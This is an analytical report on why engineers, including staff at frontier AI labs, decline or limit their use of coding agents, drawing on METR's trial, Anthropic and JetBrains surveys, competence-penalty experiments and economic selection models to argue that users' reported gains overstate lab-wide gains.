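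Limited evidence suggests that running more agents in parallel saves more time. Among the seven technical staff whose transcripts METR analysed, the person with the largest estimated time savings ran an average of at least 2.32 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR could not establish that the extra agents caused the savings, and some of the extra tasks may have been less valuable.

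According to Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, 84% of Claude Code users in its data ran only one or two agents at a time, so most had at most one other agent to attend to while waiting for the first.

Supervising agents can also be tiring, which a comparison in minutes doesn't measure. In the JetBrains survey, 31% of technical users said agents increased their cognitive load, though 51% said agents reduced it. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired." The number of hours people said they had saved was almost unrelated to how they rated their cognitive load.

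### Explaining what the agent doesn't know

In the "cold start problem" at Anthropic, explaining a task to Claude can take longer than doing it oneself. Much of this time is the same for a short task as for a long one, so it matters most for short tasks. If explaining takes five minutes and checking takes three, even an agent that finishes instantly and never fails saves only two minutes on a ten-minute job. The Anthropic respondent who rarely used Claude for tasks of less than ten minutes was probably judging sensibly.

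An engineer who writes a file of instructions for an AI assistant, such as AGENTS.md, can reuse it across many tasks. If the file takes two hours to write and saves her five minutes per task, she recovers the time after 24 tasks. That is worthwhile for code she will maintain for years, but it may not be for a researcher who will abandon the code in two weeks if the experiment fails.

### Checking and repairing the agent's work

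Anthropic suggests that some of its employees may have saved time with Claude because they chose work they could check quickly, while others may have spent more time because they worked in areas where Claude needed more guidance. Some of the second group might have been better off doing those tasks without Claude.

At JetBrains, 67 technical users of agents gave a usable answer about what had made them lose time. The percentages in the table add up to more than 100 because one answer could mention several problems.

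| What cost time | Share of answers | Term in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or low-quality output, including output that looked right | 49% | Repairing |
| Trouble with setup, credentials, outages or quotas | 24% | None |
| Prompting, supplying background and steering | 21% | Explaining |
| Verifying the output | 18% | Checking |

These figures count complaints, so they don't show how much time each problem took. They also don't justify abandoning agents altogether, since respondents who complained of bad output reported saving as many hours as the others. Technical staff said in 91% of their evaluations of agents that the tool had saved time that week. However, some of that saving may have come from shifting work to colleagues. Of the respondents who answered a question about this, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and they lost an average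 of 1.6 hours a week to it.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding-agent sessions, found that 59.4% of the code agents produced survived into users' commits. The agent rewrote the rest or the user discarded it. An agent may rewrite its own first draft without any effort from the user, so the remaining 40% is not a failure rate.

The study also suggests that people can benefit from declining AI for part of a task. The median cost per 100 committed lines was $2.71 in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent writes nearly everything, and $0.92 when the user and the agent both wrote code. Users also put more effort into prompting when vibe coding. But these figures leave out any time people spent coding before or after the session, so the shared approach may have taken more work than it appears.

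Checking an agent's work can be hard even for someone who watches it closely. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* (2026) describes using an agent to write a program that tells variables, theorems and definitions apart in text. The agent kept adding crude rules, such as treating any word of fewer than three characters as a variable. Similar rules were acceptable elsewhere in the program, so the author couldn't easily tell which ones were wrong. When told to remove them all, the agent left some in place. The author eventually began stopping the agent whenever such a rule appeared, and so lost much of the benefit of letting it work alone.

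Frequent mistakes are tolerable if the work would take far longer by hand. A heavy user writing on the blog Biofinysics (2026) described agents as so careless that "if agents were people working at people speed, you'd fire them." The author puts up with this because agents can produce thousands of lines of code in one sitting.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

People deciding whether to use an agent have to guess most of these times, and one experiment suggests that they can guess badly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Much better agents have since replaced the tools it tested.

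The trial had 16 developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. The developers listed real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. The developers reported their own times, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

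The developers completed 246 tasks that averaged two hours each. They could use AI on 136 of them, and mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI couldn't make them look more productive by producing longer code or splitting one change into several.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

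Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including that developers were too optimistic about AI. Developers could work without AI whenever they expected it to slow them down, so having the option shouldn't have made them slower if they had judged every task correctly. They probably used AI on tasks they should have done themselves. An earlier experiment with Copilot suggests a similar mistake. The 24 participants gained no measurable speed and generally underestimated the work needed to fix the generated code, according to *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025).

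Another likely cause of the slowdown was the developers' familiarity with their projects, which meant they could do the work quickly themselves. They seemed to lose more time with AI on the kinds of task they knew best. But a developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points, such as when someone saves a change) for the first time thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI.

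The other three likely causes made AI less useful. The projects were large and complex, and the AI's output was often unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. In recordings of 44 tasks, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. The AI also lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. One developer knew that a particular line had to stay because of an unusual case involving older data, but found it very hard to give the model this kind of background.

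Another developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding all the changes and doing it by hand. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) lists questions that organisations using agents now face, including when another attempt is no longer worthwhile. Time already spent on failed attempts shouldn't affect that decision. If a failed attempt means doing the whole task by hand, another attempt is worthwhile only if it takes less time than its chance of success multiplied by the time the task would take by hand. For a 12-minute attempt at a task that would take 30 minutes by hand, the chance of success must be above 40%.

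Lack of practice may explain some of the slowdown, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. But they showed no clear improvement during their first 30 to 50 hours with it. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience was faster with AI, as The Pragmatic Engineer reported. After the paper appeared online, a second developer, who was slower with AI, said they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. Including both developers reduces the estimated time saving for the experienced group from about 25% to roughly zero, but two people are too few to show whether practice helps.

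The result may also not apply to other kinds of work. Becker and colleagues say it is consistent with large gains from AI on new projects or in unfamiliar code. Developers who relied heavily on AI may have declined to take part. METR later suggested that the trial could understate AI's potential because participants worked on one task at a time rather than using several agents at once.

According to Anthropic, the conditions METR linked to the slowdown closely match the kinds of task that Anthropic's staff said they didn't give to Claude. If so, knowing when to decline AI is part of the skill of using it well, and may help explain why those staff reported gains.

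### Which costs have fallen

Developers probably lose less time to AI's mistakes now than they did during the trial. Anthropic's staff correct Claude less often, and in the company's wider study of Claude Code, the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months. Part of that decline may reflect users taking up other work, such as data analysis. Ten of METR's original developers returned for its later experiment and needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, but METR considers that estimate unreliable.

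Explaining a task to an AI agent often takes less time than it used to, because agents can find out more for themselves, as Claude did when training jobs were crashing at Anthropic. Waits may have become longer as agents take on bigger tasks, but people lose less time when they have other work to do meanwhile.

These changes could make the agent the better choice for the familiar bug. If explaining falls from eight minutes to four and the chance of failure from 40% to 20%, the agent's fix takes 28 minutes in total, two fewer than doing it by hand. If she does other work while she waits, it takes only 16 minutes of her attention. Nine of those minutes go to checking, so any further saving depends increasingly on how quickly she can trust the result.

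### Why some researchers still decline

Research code can be hard to hand over because its author doesn't yet know what it should do. In *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, on John D. Cook's blog, a researcher explains that the code is itself the product of the research, so it can't be fully specified in advance. The same researcher uses Codex and says it can be steered into improving the code it writes. The difficulty is therefore a reason to keep parts of the work, or to hand it over in small steps, rather than to avoid agents completely.

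Writing code can also be how someone works out what to build. Keleher (2026), in *It's 2026, and I'm still leery of using LLMs to generate code*, says that writing code forces him to settle details such as what should happen when a user deletes an account after posting. With an agent, he would still have to make those decisions while explaining the task or checking the result, so he would save only the typing, which may be a small part of the work.

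In Blopig's *Scientific Acceleration with Agentic Coding in 2026* (2026), a researcher who works on AI for chemistry reports that agents seem able to build each component of the researcher's system, but that the complete system is too complex for them. Models also still make chemical mistakes, so someone who understands the chemistry has to judge the results. None of these three writers is known to work at a frontier lab, and Anthropic's interviews from August 2025 remain the fullest account from inside one.

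Researchers also have reason to write their own code when results are hard to verify. Bugs in ordinary software often cause visible failures, but a bug in an experiment can make a good idea look useless without the researcher ever finding out.

Suppose a researcher can test 100 ideas, 20 of which would work, and a hidden bug in a test's code always makes a good idea look like a failure. If 5% of the tests she codes herself have such a bug, she will find 19 of the good ideas. If an AI agent writes the code and 20% of the tests have one, she will find only 16. But if the agent lets her test 200 ideas, 40 of them good, she will find 32. She should write the code herself if computing power limits her to 100 tests either way, and use the agent if her own coding time was the limit.

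Quick, rough tests are a good use of agents even in original research, because a wrong answer from one wastes less than a wrong answer that decides what goes into a lab's next large model. Willison (2026) quotes the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who says he now needs only Claude Code and a few days of computing to find out whether a question is worth pursuing.

People who decline agents are not necessarily weaker engineers. Agarwal and colleagues studied 584 engineers at JetBrains, 178 of whom had no recorded use of coding agents. In the seven weeks before the main study period, those 178 made a median of 65 commits, compared with 52 for the agent users. The difference could be due to chance, and some of the 178 may have used chatbots or other tools that the company's records didn't cover.

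A sound decision to decline AI can become outdated without the person noticing, because someone who works by hand never sees how long the agent would have taken. In *~6 months of "agentic" coding*, Sathe describes doubting that agents were relevant to his kind of work until he borrowed a friend's Claude Code. He tried it on an old Minecraft mod of his own, and it worked. Success on such a self-contained project is weak evidence about research code, but the test took little effort, and he knew the program well enough to judge the result.

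## Reputation, craft, skill and principle as reasons to decline

Some people would decline an AI agent even if it always saved them time. An engineer may expect colleagues to think less of her for using one, or she may enjoy writing code herself. She may want to keep the skills she needs to check an agent's work, or object to the tool on principle. The evidence is strongest for reputation, and most of it comes from outside the labs.

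### The competence penalty

A large Chinese technology company installed an AI coding assistant, similar to GitHub Copilot, on all its engineers' computers and promoted it heavily. Business-school researchers Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu found that a year later, only 41% of its 28,698 software engineers had tried it. The figure was 43% for men and 31% for women, and engineers aged 32 or over also used it less. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) describes the experiment and survey the researchers used to try to explain these findings.

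In the experiment, 1,026 engineers reviewed identical Python code. The researchers varied whether the supposed author was a man or a woman, and whether he or she had used AI. On an 11-point scale, reviewers rated the competence of authors who had used AI at 6.18, about 9% lower than the 6.80 they gave the others. Their ratings of the code hardly differed, so LeadDev was wrong to report that they rated the code 9% worse.

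The competence penalty for using AI was 0.83 points for women and 0.41 for men. Reviewers who didn't use AI took off 0.90 points on average, while those who did showed no significant bias. Male non-users were harshest towards women, taking off 1.79 points. In an interview for HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*, Gai said that men faced no penalty at all, which conflicts with the 0.41-point drop. She also said that senior men who hadn't adopted AI imposed the penalty most often, so the harshest judges may have had the most influence over other people's careers.

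A survey asked 919 engineers how strongly they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that a manager who knew they used AI would think less of their coding ability. Among those who expected almost no penalty, 61% used AI, compared with 33% of those who answered above 4. Hujber's *Employee use and perceived impacts on their competence* quotes the researchers' conclusion that fear of this penalty explained the gaps in adoption better than other factors, such as the perceived effort of learning the tool.

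But most of these engineers had little fear of judgement. The average score was 1.96 for women and 1.75 for men, near the bottom of the scale. Even among the least worried, 39% didn't use AI, so this fear can explain only part of the low uptake. It may not explain the whole gender gap either, since women are more likely to worry about AI's ethical implications and its effect on their jobs, according to Fortune (2026).

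An experiment can show that fear of judgement changes what people do, which a survey can't. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to sort images with AI recommendations and told them that the best performers could return for a better-paid job. When the evaluator would see only their accuracy, the freelancers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator would also see how often they switched, they switched in 26.2% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

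The freelancers relied on AI less even though Almog had told them that evaluators would consider only how accurate they were likely to be on the same AI-assisted task. Their fear of being marked down was realistic. When Almog later had returning freelancers rate one another, they gave lower ratings to those who relied heavily on AI, although only accuracy affected their pay. Gai recommends that companies judge people's work rather than how they produced it, but Almog's results suggest that announcing such a policy may not be enough. But permanent staff probably worry less about one evaluator's impression than freelancers competing for a repeat job do, and accepting a recommendation is different from delegating a project to an agent.

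### Whether the penalty reverses in a lab

Nearly everyone at a frontier lab uses AI. The closest test of such conditions took place at Microsoft in late 2025. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, asked 447 engineers to review four pieces of code each. They randomly varied whether each piece's supposed author was junior or very senior, and whether the accompanying message disclosed AI use.

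Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the code or its author. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one in the Chinese experiment. Butler and colleagues think the most likely reason is that 97.8% of their participants used AI to write code. If reviewers who don't use AI deducted 0.90 points for disclosed AI use and other reviewers deducted nothing, the average penalty would be about 0.53 points at a company where 59% of reviewers don't use AI, and 0.02 points at one where 2.2% don't. Even at the second company, an engineer whose manager doesn't use AI could still be rated lower.

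Some of the Microsoft reviewers may have overlooked the disclosure, which would hide a real penalty. At least some noticed it, since reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on code with the disclosure and only 7 of 236 on code without it. The two companies are also in different countries, so widespread use may not be the only reason their results differ.

The penalty disappeared at Microsoft, but disclosing AI use didn't raise anyone's ratings either. Being senior raised them, even though the code was the same. Employers can still reverse the incentive. Shopify expects all its staff to use AI effectively, and Coinbase has fired engineers for not adopting the tools, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). Some Google staff have AI goals in their performance reviews, which is a milder form of the same pressure. An engineer at such a company probably has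 more to fear from her manager if she avoids AI than from her colleagues if she uses it.

No frontier lab appears to have published a comparable experiment. One of Anthropic's interviewees, the back-end engineer who built a complex interface, told surprised designers that Claude had done the work and that the engineer had "just prompted it". The engineer clearly felt no need to hide using Claude, but people who do hide their use are unlikely to mention it in an interview with their employer.

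### Enjoyment and craft

Anthropic's staff differed on whether they missed writing code. One, who had been programming for 25 years, called the change "the end of an era" and said that feeling competent at programming was a core part of their job satisfaction. Another found a day of prompting Claude much less fulfilling than putting on some music and writing the code themselves. A third missed the state of flow but would "gladly give that up" to get more done. A fourth had expected to feel scared or bored, but realised that what they enjoyed was the result.

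One employee said that the more excited they were about a task, the less likely they were to use Claude for it. This reason to decline has nothing to do with speed, but it rarely seems to determine whether people use Claude. More than half of the staff's Claude-assisted work was work they would have enjoyed, or at least not minded, doing themselves.

Some people also missed asking their colleagues for help. One now sent 80–90% of their questions to Claude. Another disliked hearing "have you asked Claude?" because they valued working with people in person. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came to them less often, but accepted that the junior staff got better answers and learned faster.

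Anthropic didn't count how many interviewees felt this way, and nobody it quotes had given up Claude for that reason. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, a 2026 study of developers' online discussions, lists the loss of professional meaning among the burdens developers describe. But people who post about that subject are probably less happy with AI than most.

A better agent would make this reason stronger, because it could do more of the work that people enjoy. Declining to use it would also mean giving up more output. If AI doubles an engineer's output, coding by hand for four hours means forgoing an extra four hours' worth of work. At a speedup of 10x, she forgoes 36 hours' worth. An employer could allow some hand coding for the sake of morale, but the reason would disappear only if she came to enjoy something else about the job.

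### Fear of losing skills

Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it. One employee worried more about this problem than about being unable to code alone. Another explained that someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of code and documentation that doesn't help solve it, but learns how the system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so its user learns less.

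Some engineers therefore occasionally do a task by hand even when they know Claude could do it. Others are unconcerned. One admitted their skills were declining but thought they could recover them if necessary, and another expected nobody would ever need to go back to coding without AI.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested part of this fear. According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, 52 mostly junior engineers built two features with Trio, a Python library they didn't know, and were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz shortly afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and those without it 67%. The gap was widest on debugging, the skill people most need for catching an agent's mistakes. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

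Scores also varied a lot with how people used the assistant.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to debug or verify their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
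| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

Participants who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as people who worked without AI, and took just two and a half minutes longer than those who left everything to the assistant. But these groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable engineers may have asked better questions.

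The experiment concerns learning something new, while experienced staff mostly fear losing what they already know. The quiz also came too soon to measure lasting effects, and the assistant answered questions in a sidebar rather than working alone like an agent. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) likewise cautions that such results don't establish durable skill loss. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a larger experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems. Those who had used AI did worse and gave up more readily when they had to continue without it, but solving fraction problems is very different from doing AI research.

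The fear is therefore more justified for someone learning a field than for a veteran. A senior engineer at Anthropic made the same distinction, saying they had learned to judge code "the hard way" but would need deliberate effort to keep improving if they were starting now.

In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), 210 people explained why they had never tried AI programming tools or had stopped using them, and 45 of them (21.4%) were concerned about becoming or remaining self-sufficient programmers. Scientists probably resemble researchers at AI labs more closely than other surveyed groups do, though few of them have colleagues who use agents all day.

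An engineer can protect her skills without giving up agents. If she does one task a week by hand and it takes an hour longer, she spends about four extra hours a month on practice. That is worthwhile if it helps her catch one mistake a month that would have taken more than four hours to fix. She could also ask an agent to explain its code. The need to practise would largely disappear only if agents became reliable enough that nobody had to check their work.

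### Security, ownership and ethical objections

Developers who refuse AI rarely cite principle as the reason. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) asked 38 non-users why they didn't use it. About 23% lacked the skills or time, 21% had no need for it, and 19% found it not good enough. Security concerns accounted for 13% and regulation or company policy for 10%. Copyright, loss of skill, and privacy and ethics were each below 10%. With so few people, one person's answer changes a figure by nearly three points.

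*Conversational AI as a Coding Assistant*, a 2025 survey, found that 31 respondents (22%) never used large language models for coding. Most gave practical reasons or didn't trust the output, and a smaller group refused on ethical, environmental or ideological grounds. Their references to assignments and lecture videos suggest that many were students. None of these surveys, including the one of scientists, covers staff at frontier labs.

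Some of these objections should be weaker at a lab. An engineer who sends confidential code to her own company's model isn't giving it to another firm, although she would be if she used a competitor's. The company can approve a secure tool for everyone, as Google did when it offered Claude through Antigravity. Its lawyers can decide who bears the risk if AI-written code infringes a copyright. People who object to AI altogether are unlikely to take a job developing it.

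Unease about automating one's own job could be more common at a lab, where the work is to improve the models. One Anthropic employee said it felt like "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". Another was optimistic in the short term but expected AI to make them and many others irrelevant eventually. Neither said they used Claude less as a result. Declining to use Claude would hardly protect one engineer's job if all her colleagues kept using it, and she might lose her job sooner. An assurance about her future could ease that worry, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks AI development should go more slowly.

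### Three ways of declining

People with any of these reasons can refuse AI openly, use it as little as possible without saying so, or, under a mandate, run the tool without relying on it. Each behavior appears differently in usage logs, and each can be mistaken for something else.

| Form | What the person does | What the logs show | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Uses no AI tool | No activity | Being on leave, or using a tool the company doesn't track |
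| Quiet minimal use | Asks a short question now and then | Weekly activity, few tokens | A job with few tasks that suit an agent |
| Nominal compliance | Runs agents to meet a target and ignores the output | Weekly activity, sometimes many tokens | A researcher who tries many approaches and discards most |

Suppose that in a lab of 100 people, three refuse AI, twelve use it minimally and ten comply in name only. The lab would report 97% weekly use, even though a quarter of its staff decline AI for most of their work. If it counted only people who had used AI recently, as OpenAI does for Codex, it would exclude the three refusers and report 100%.

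Open refusal seems rare where AI use is normal. In the Microsoft experiment, 2.2% of participants (about ten people) said they never used AI to generate code, and another 18.1% (about 81) said they did so only occasionally. Butler and colleagues didn't ask them why, so some may be quietly declining and others may just write little code. Yegge claims, without support, that 20% of Google's engineers refuse AI outright, which would be much higher than the 2.2% in the Microsoft experiment.

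Anthropic's survey can't distinguish people who refused to use AI a year earlier from those who used it lightly. The lowest answer for that period was 0–20% of a person's work, so someone who avoided AI completely would have ticked the same box as someone who used it for one task in six.

Nominal compliance is the hardest form to detect because the people doing it are trying to look like users. The clearest example is the Amazon employees who ran agents on unnecessary work, though they may have used AI for useful work too. People like them can also distort studies of how much AI helps. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows 802 developers at a company with a "2x" mandate, comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI. Developers who started only to satisfy the mandate would count as adopters and lower the estimated gain for those who rely on the tools.

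People may misreport their AI use when asked directly. Gai warns that staff who fear a competence penalty may lie about how much they use AI if their employer makes them report it. Almog cites a university survey in which people under-reported their use for a similar reason. When employers require staff to use AI, staff have reason to exaggerate their use instead.

A lab could learn more by checking how much of each person's agent output ends up in finished work. Someone who uses agents only to appear compliant would keep almost none of it, but the same could be true of a researcher whose experiments keep failing. To tell them apart, the lab would have to ask people, ideally in an anonymous survey about particular tasks they recently chose to do by hand.

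## Why users' gains overstate what everyone would gain

Most estimates of how much AI helps come from people who chose to use it. These estimates can be accurate for those people but too high for a whole laboratory, because colleagues who use AI little or not at all may have less to gain. Economists have long faced the same problem in studies of job training and farm technology, where people also choose whether to enroll or adopt.

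### The effects on users, non-users and everyone

The effect on users is the average gain among the people who chose to use the tool. The effect on non-users is the average gain the others would get if they used it, which nobody can observe directly. The effect on everyone is the average gain if all staff used the tool.

Comparing users' output with non-users' output doesn't measure any of these effects, because the two groups may have differed before the tool arrived:

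observed gap = effect on users + gap that existed before the tool

Suppose a lab introduces a coding agent, and the engineers who adopt it were already completing 12 tasks a month while their colleagues completed 10. The agent raises the adopters' output by half, to 18 tasks. They now complete eight more tasks than their colleagues, but only six of those come from the agent. A manager who credited the agent with the whole gap would think it had raised output by 80%.

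The earlier gap can also favour the non-users. It may have done so at JetBrains, where the non-users' median was 65 commits and the agent users' was 52. If agents had then raised the users' median by half, to 78, the users would have led by only 13 commits even though agents had added 26. This is a good reason to measure the earlier gap rather than assume users were always more productive.

Strictly, the right baseline is the gap that would exist today if nobody had the tool. The gap in past output is only a rough substitute, because people also change projects.

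Surveys that ask people how much AI speeds up their own work avoid this problem, since respondents compare their output with what they themselves would produce without AI. But an average of users' answers still leaves out the non-users:

effect on everyone = share of users × effect on users + share of non-users × effect on non-users

If 30% of a lab's staff use a tool and gain 60% on average, full adoption would produce an average gain of 60% only if the other 70% gained just as much. If they gained 10%, the average across all staff would be 25%.

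### How the average falls as more people join

Suppose everyone at a lab produced the same amount before AI, and the gain from using it falls evenly from 200% for the keenest person to 0% for the most reluctant. The average gain would be 180% for the keenest fifth, 20% for the most reluctant fifth, and 100% for the whole staff. If only the keenest fifth used AI, even an accurate survey of users would show nearly twice the average gain that the lab would get if everyone used it.

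The table shows what happens as people take up the tool in order of keenness.

| Share of staff using AI | Average gain among users | Gain for the next person to join | Rise in the lab's total output so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180% | 160% | 36% |
| 50% | 150% | 100% | 75% |
| 80% | 120% | 40% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% | None left to join | 100% |

When 20% of staff use AI and gain 180% on average, the lab's output is up by 36%. If the other 80% of staff also started using it, output would rise by another 64 percentage points, because they would gain only 80% on average. Assuming that they would gain as much as current users would put the increase at 144 points. When 80% of staff already use AI, persuading the rest adds four points.

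Nearly everyone at OpenAI already uses agents, so this arithmetic matters more there for comparing heavy users with light users than for comparing users with non-users. We don't know how much a light user would gain by using agents heavily. The 90th-percentile user in OpenAI's research organisation spends about $6,400 a day more than the median researcher, and may have dozens of experiments for her agents to run. A colleague with only two experiments worth running could spend the same amount and gain almost nothing.

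The example assumes that the keenest people gain most, which requires them to have some idea of how much they would gain. METR's 2025 trial found that developers could be badly wrong about this. If keenness had nothing to do with gains, any fifth of the staff would gain about 100% on average, and a survey of users would correctly estimate the average gain for all staff. Real staff probably fall between these extremes, so the example is a better guide to the direction of the error than to its size.

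### Low gains or high costs

Economists call this pattern selection on gains. The standard model comes from A. D. Roy's *Some Thoughts on the Distribution of Earnings* (1951), which describes a village where people can either hunt rabbits or catch trout. Each person chooses the work that pays them more. The fishermen may earn far more than they would by hunting, but most of the hunters would earn less if they switched to fishing.

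Applied to an AI tool, the model predicts that a person will use it if:

gain from using the tool > cost of using it

The obstacles to using an AI assistant can include the time needed to learn it, the trouble of getting permission, and the risk that colleagues will think less of the user. If these obstacles are the same for everyone, the users must be the people with the larger gains. But if they vary, someone who would gain a lot may still not use the assistant.

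A study of maize farmers in Kenya suggests that non-users don't always have less to gain. Hybrid maize raised yields considerably on average, but many farmers didn't plant it. In *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (2011), the economist Tavneet Suri used records of the same households over several years to estimate how much different farmers gained from it. Those who planted it consistently had moderate gains, while those who switched in and out gained roughly nothing. The group with the highest estimated gains didn't plant it at all, because poor infrastructure made it expensive for them to obtain. Since they never planted it, the estimate of their gains depends on Suri's model.

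A lab's future will probably look very different depending on whether its non-users would gain little from an agent or face high barriers to using one. Suppose half the staff at each of two labs use an agent and gain 100%. At the first lab, the other half would gain only 10%, while at the second, the other half would gain 150% but can't get access.

| | First lab | Second lab |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on users | 100% | 100% |
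| Effect on non-users | 10% | 150% |
| Effect on everyone | 55% | 125% |
| Rise in output so far | 50% | 50% |
| Further rise if everyone used the agent | 5 points | 75 points |

A survey of users would produce the same result at both labs, overstating the effect on everyone at the first and understating it at the second.

AI companies probably have both kinds of non-user. An engineer who can fix a bug in her own code faster than she can explain it to an agent has little to gain from using one for that task. The Google engineers who wanted Claude but couldn't use it were more like the Kenyan farmers with high costs. An engineer who avoids AI because she fears what her manager will think is also more like those farmers.

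Using an assistant sometimes takes a lot of effort only at first. If an engineer needs 20 hours to learn to use an agent well, and it then saves her half an hour a week, learning it isn't worthwhile for a six-month project, because she would save only 13 hours. Over two years she would save 52 hours, so learning it would be worthwhile.

A company can tell the two groups apart by removing an obstacle to using the tool and seeing what people do. If people take up the tool and keep using it, the obstacle was probably holding them back. If they try it and stop, as many of Microsoft's longer-serving developers did with Copilot, they probably had little to gain.

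Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic already have their companies' own tools, so lack of access probably isn't holding most light users back. Some may lack practice or dislike working with agents, but others probably have work that suits agents less well. A large hidden gain like the one in Kenya is therefore less likely at these labs, and heavy users' gains are more likely to overstate what their colleagues would get.

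### Who answered Anthropic's surveys

One of Anthropic's most widely read productivity figures came mainly from its heaviest users. For its assessment of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed 18 technical staff, recruited primarily from the 30 employees who used Claude Code most. They spent more than two hours testing the model on their own AI research tasks and taking notes, then estimated how much more productive it made them. The table compares their answers with those from two later surveys.

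| Model and date | Respondents | Median gain | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 technical staff, mainly from the top 30 Claude Code users | 100% | 220% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 staff | 100% | 152% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 staff from research teams | About 300% (4x) | Not reported as an ordinary mean |

The Opus 4.6 estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, according to the model's system card, the document Anthropic publishes with each model (quoted in *The Memo*, lifearchitect, 2026).

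The top 30 users could be very unlike their colleagues. If 500 people at a company used Claude Code, and their gains fell evenly from 200% for the heaviest user to 0% for the lightest, the top 30 would gain 194% on average and the whole group 100%. The actual distribution of gains at Anthropic is unknown, and its heaviest users may not be the people who gain most.

A few large answers also raised the means. In the Opus 4.5 survey, nine of the 18 people reported gains of at least 100%. The other nine each reported less than 100%, so the first nine must have averaged more than 340% for the group's mean to reach 220%. In the Opus 4.6 survey, removing one person who reported 700% would lower the mean from 152% to about 115%. The medians therefore better describe the typical respondent, but the respondents may still not be typical of the company.

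Choosing heavy users made sense because Anthropic originally wanted to know whether Opus 4.5 could completely automate the work of a junior researcher, and people who use Claude all day are well placed to judge what it can do. None of the 18 thought the model had crossed Anthropic's threshold. That is more reassuring from heavy users than from people who seldom use it, because any optimism would have inclined them to say it had. The sample is misleading only if someone treats its 100% median as the gain across Anthropic.

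Anthropic's August 2025 survey, which reached a wider group of staff, found an average gain of 50%, half the gain that heavy users reported with Opus 4.5. The difference could come from the model, the respondents or both, because Opus 4.5 was better than the models available in August.

### The poll of 130 researchers

The March 2026 poll, which had a median of about 4x, is harder to dismiss as a survey of enthusiasts, because Anthropic took responses from across its research teams. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that the answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of around 4x. In a geometric mean, answers of 2x and 8x average out to 4x, so a few very large answers distort it less than they would an ordinary mean.

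The poll's size reduces the error due to chance. With 16 people picked at random, the median for the whole staff would very probably lie between the fourth-lowest and fourth-highest answers, which could be very far apart. With 130 people, it would probably lie between the 54th-lowest and 77th-lowest answers.

But a larger sample doesn't correct for who chose to answer. METR describes the survey as a Slack poll, and people with little to report may have ignored it. Suppose the poll reached 260 people and half replied. In the extreme case where everyone who didn't reply would have answered below 4x, 4x would be the gain at the 75th percentile of the whole group rather than the median. If they were simply busy, the median would hardly change.

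Anthropic expects the true figure to be lower for a different reason. It thinks many respondents may not have considered the biases and subtleties in the question, and it cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate their gains. Any user can make this error, but self-selection would remain a problem even if everyone answered accurately.

Both problems may be worst among the people who report the largest gains. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers who used AI more, had more experience with AI tools or used Claude Code or Codex reported larger gains in the value of their work. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of its questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was somewhat suspicious of two others. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive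 work, though METR thought this increased speed or quantity more than value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

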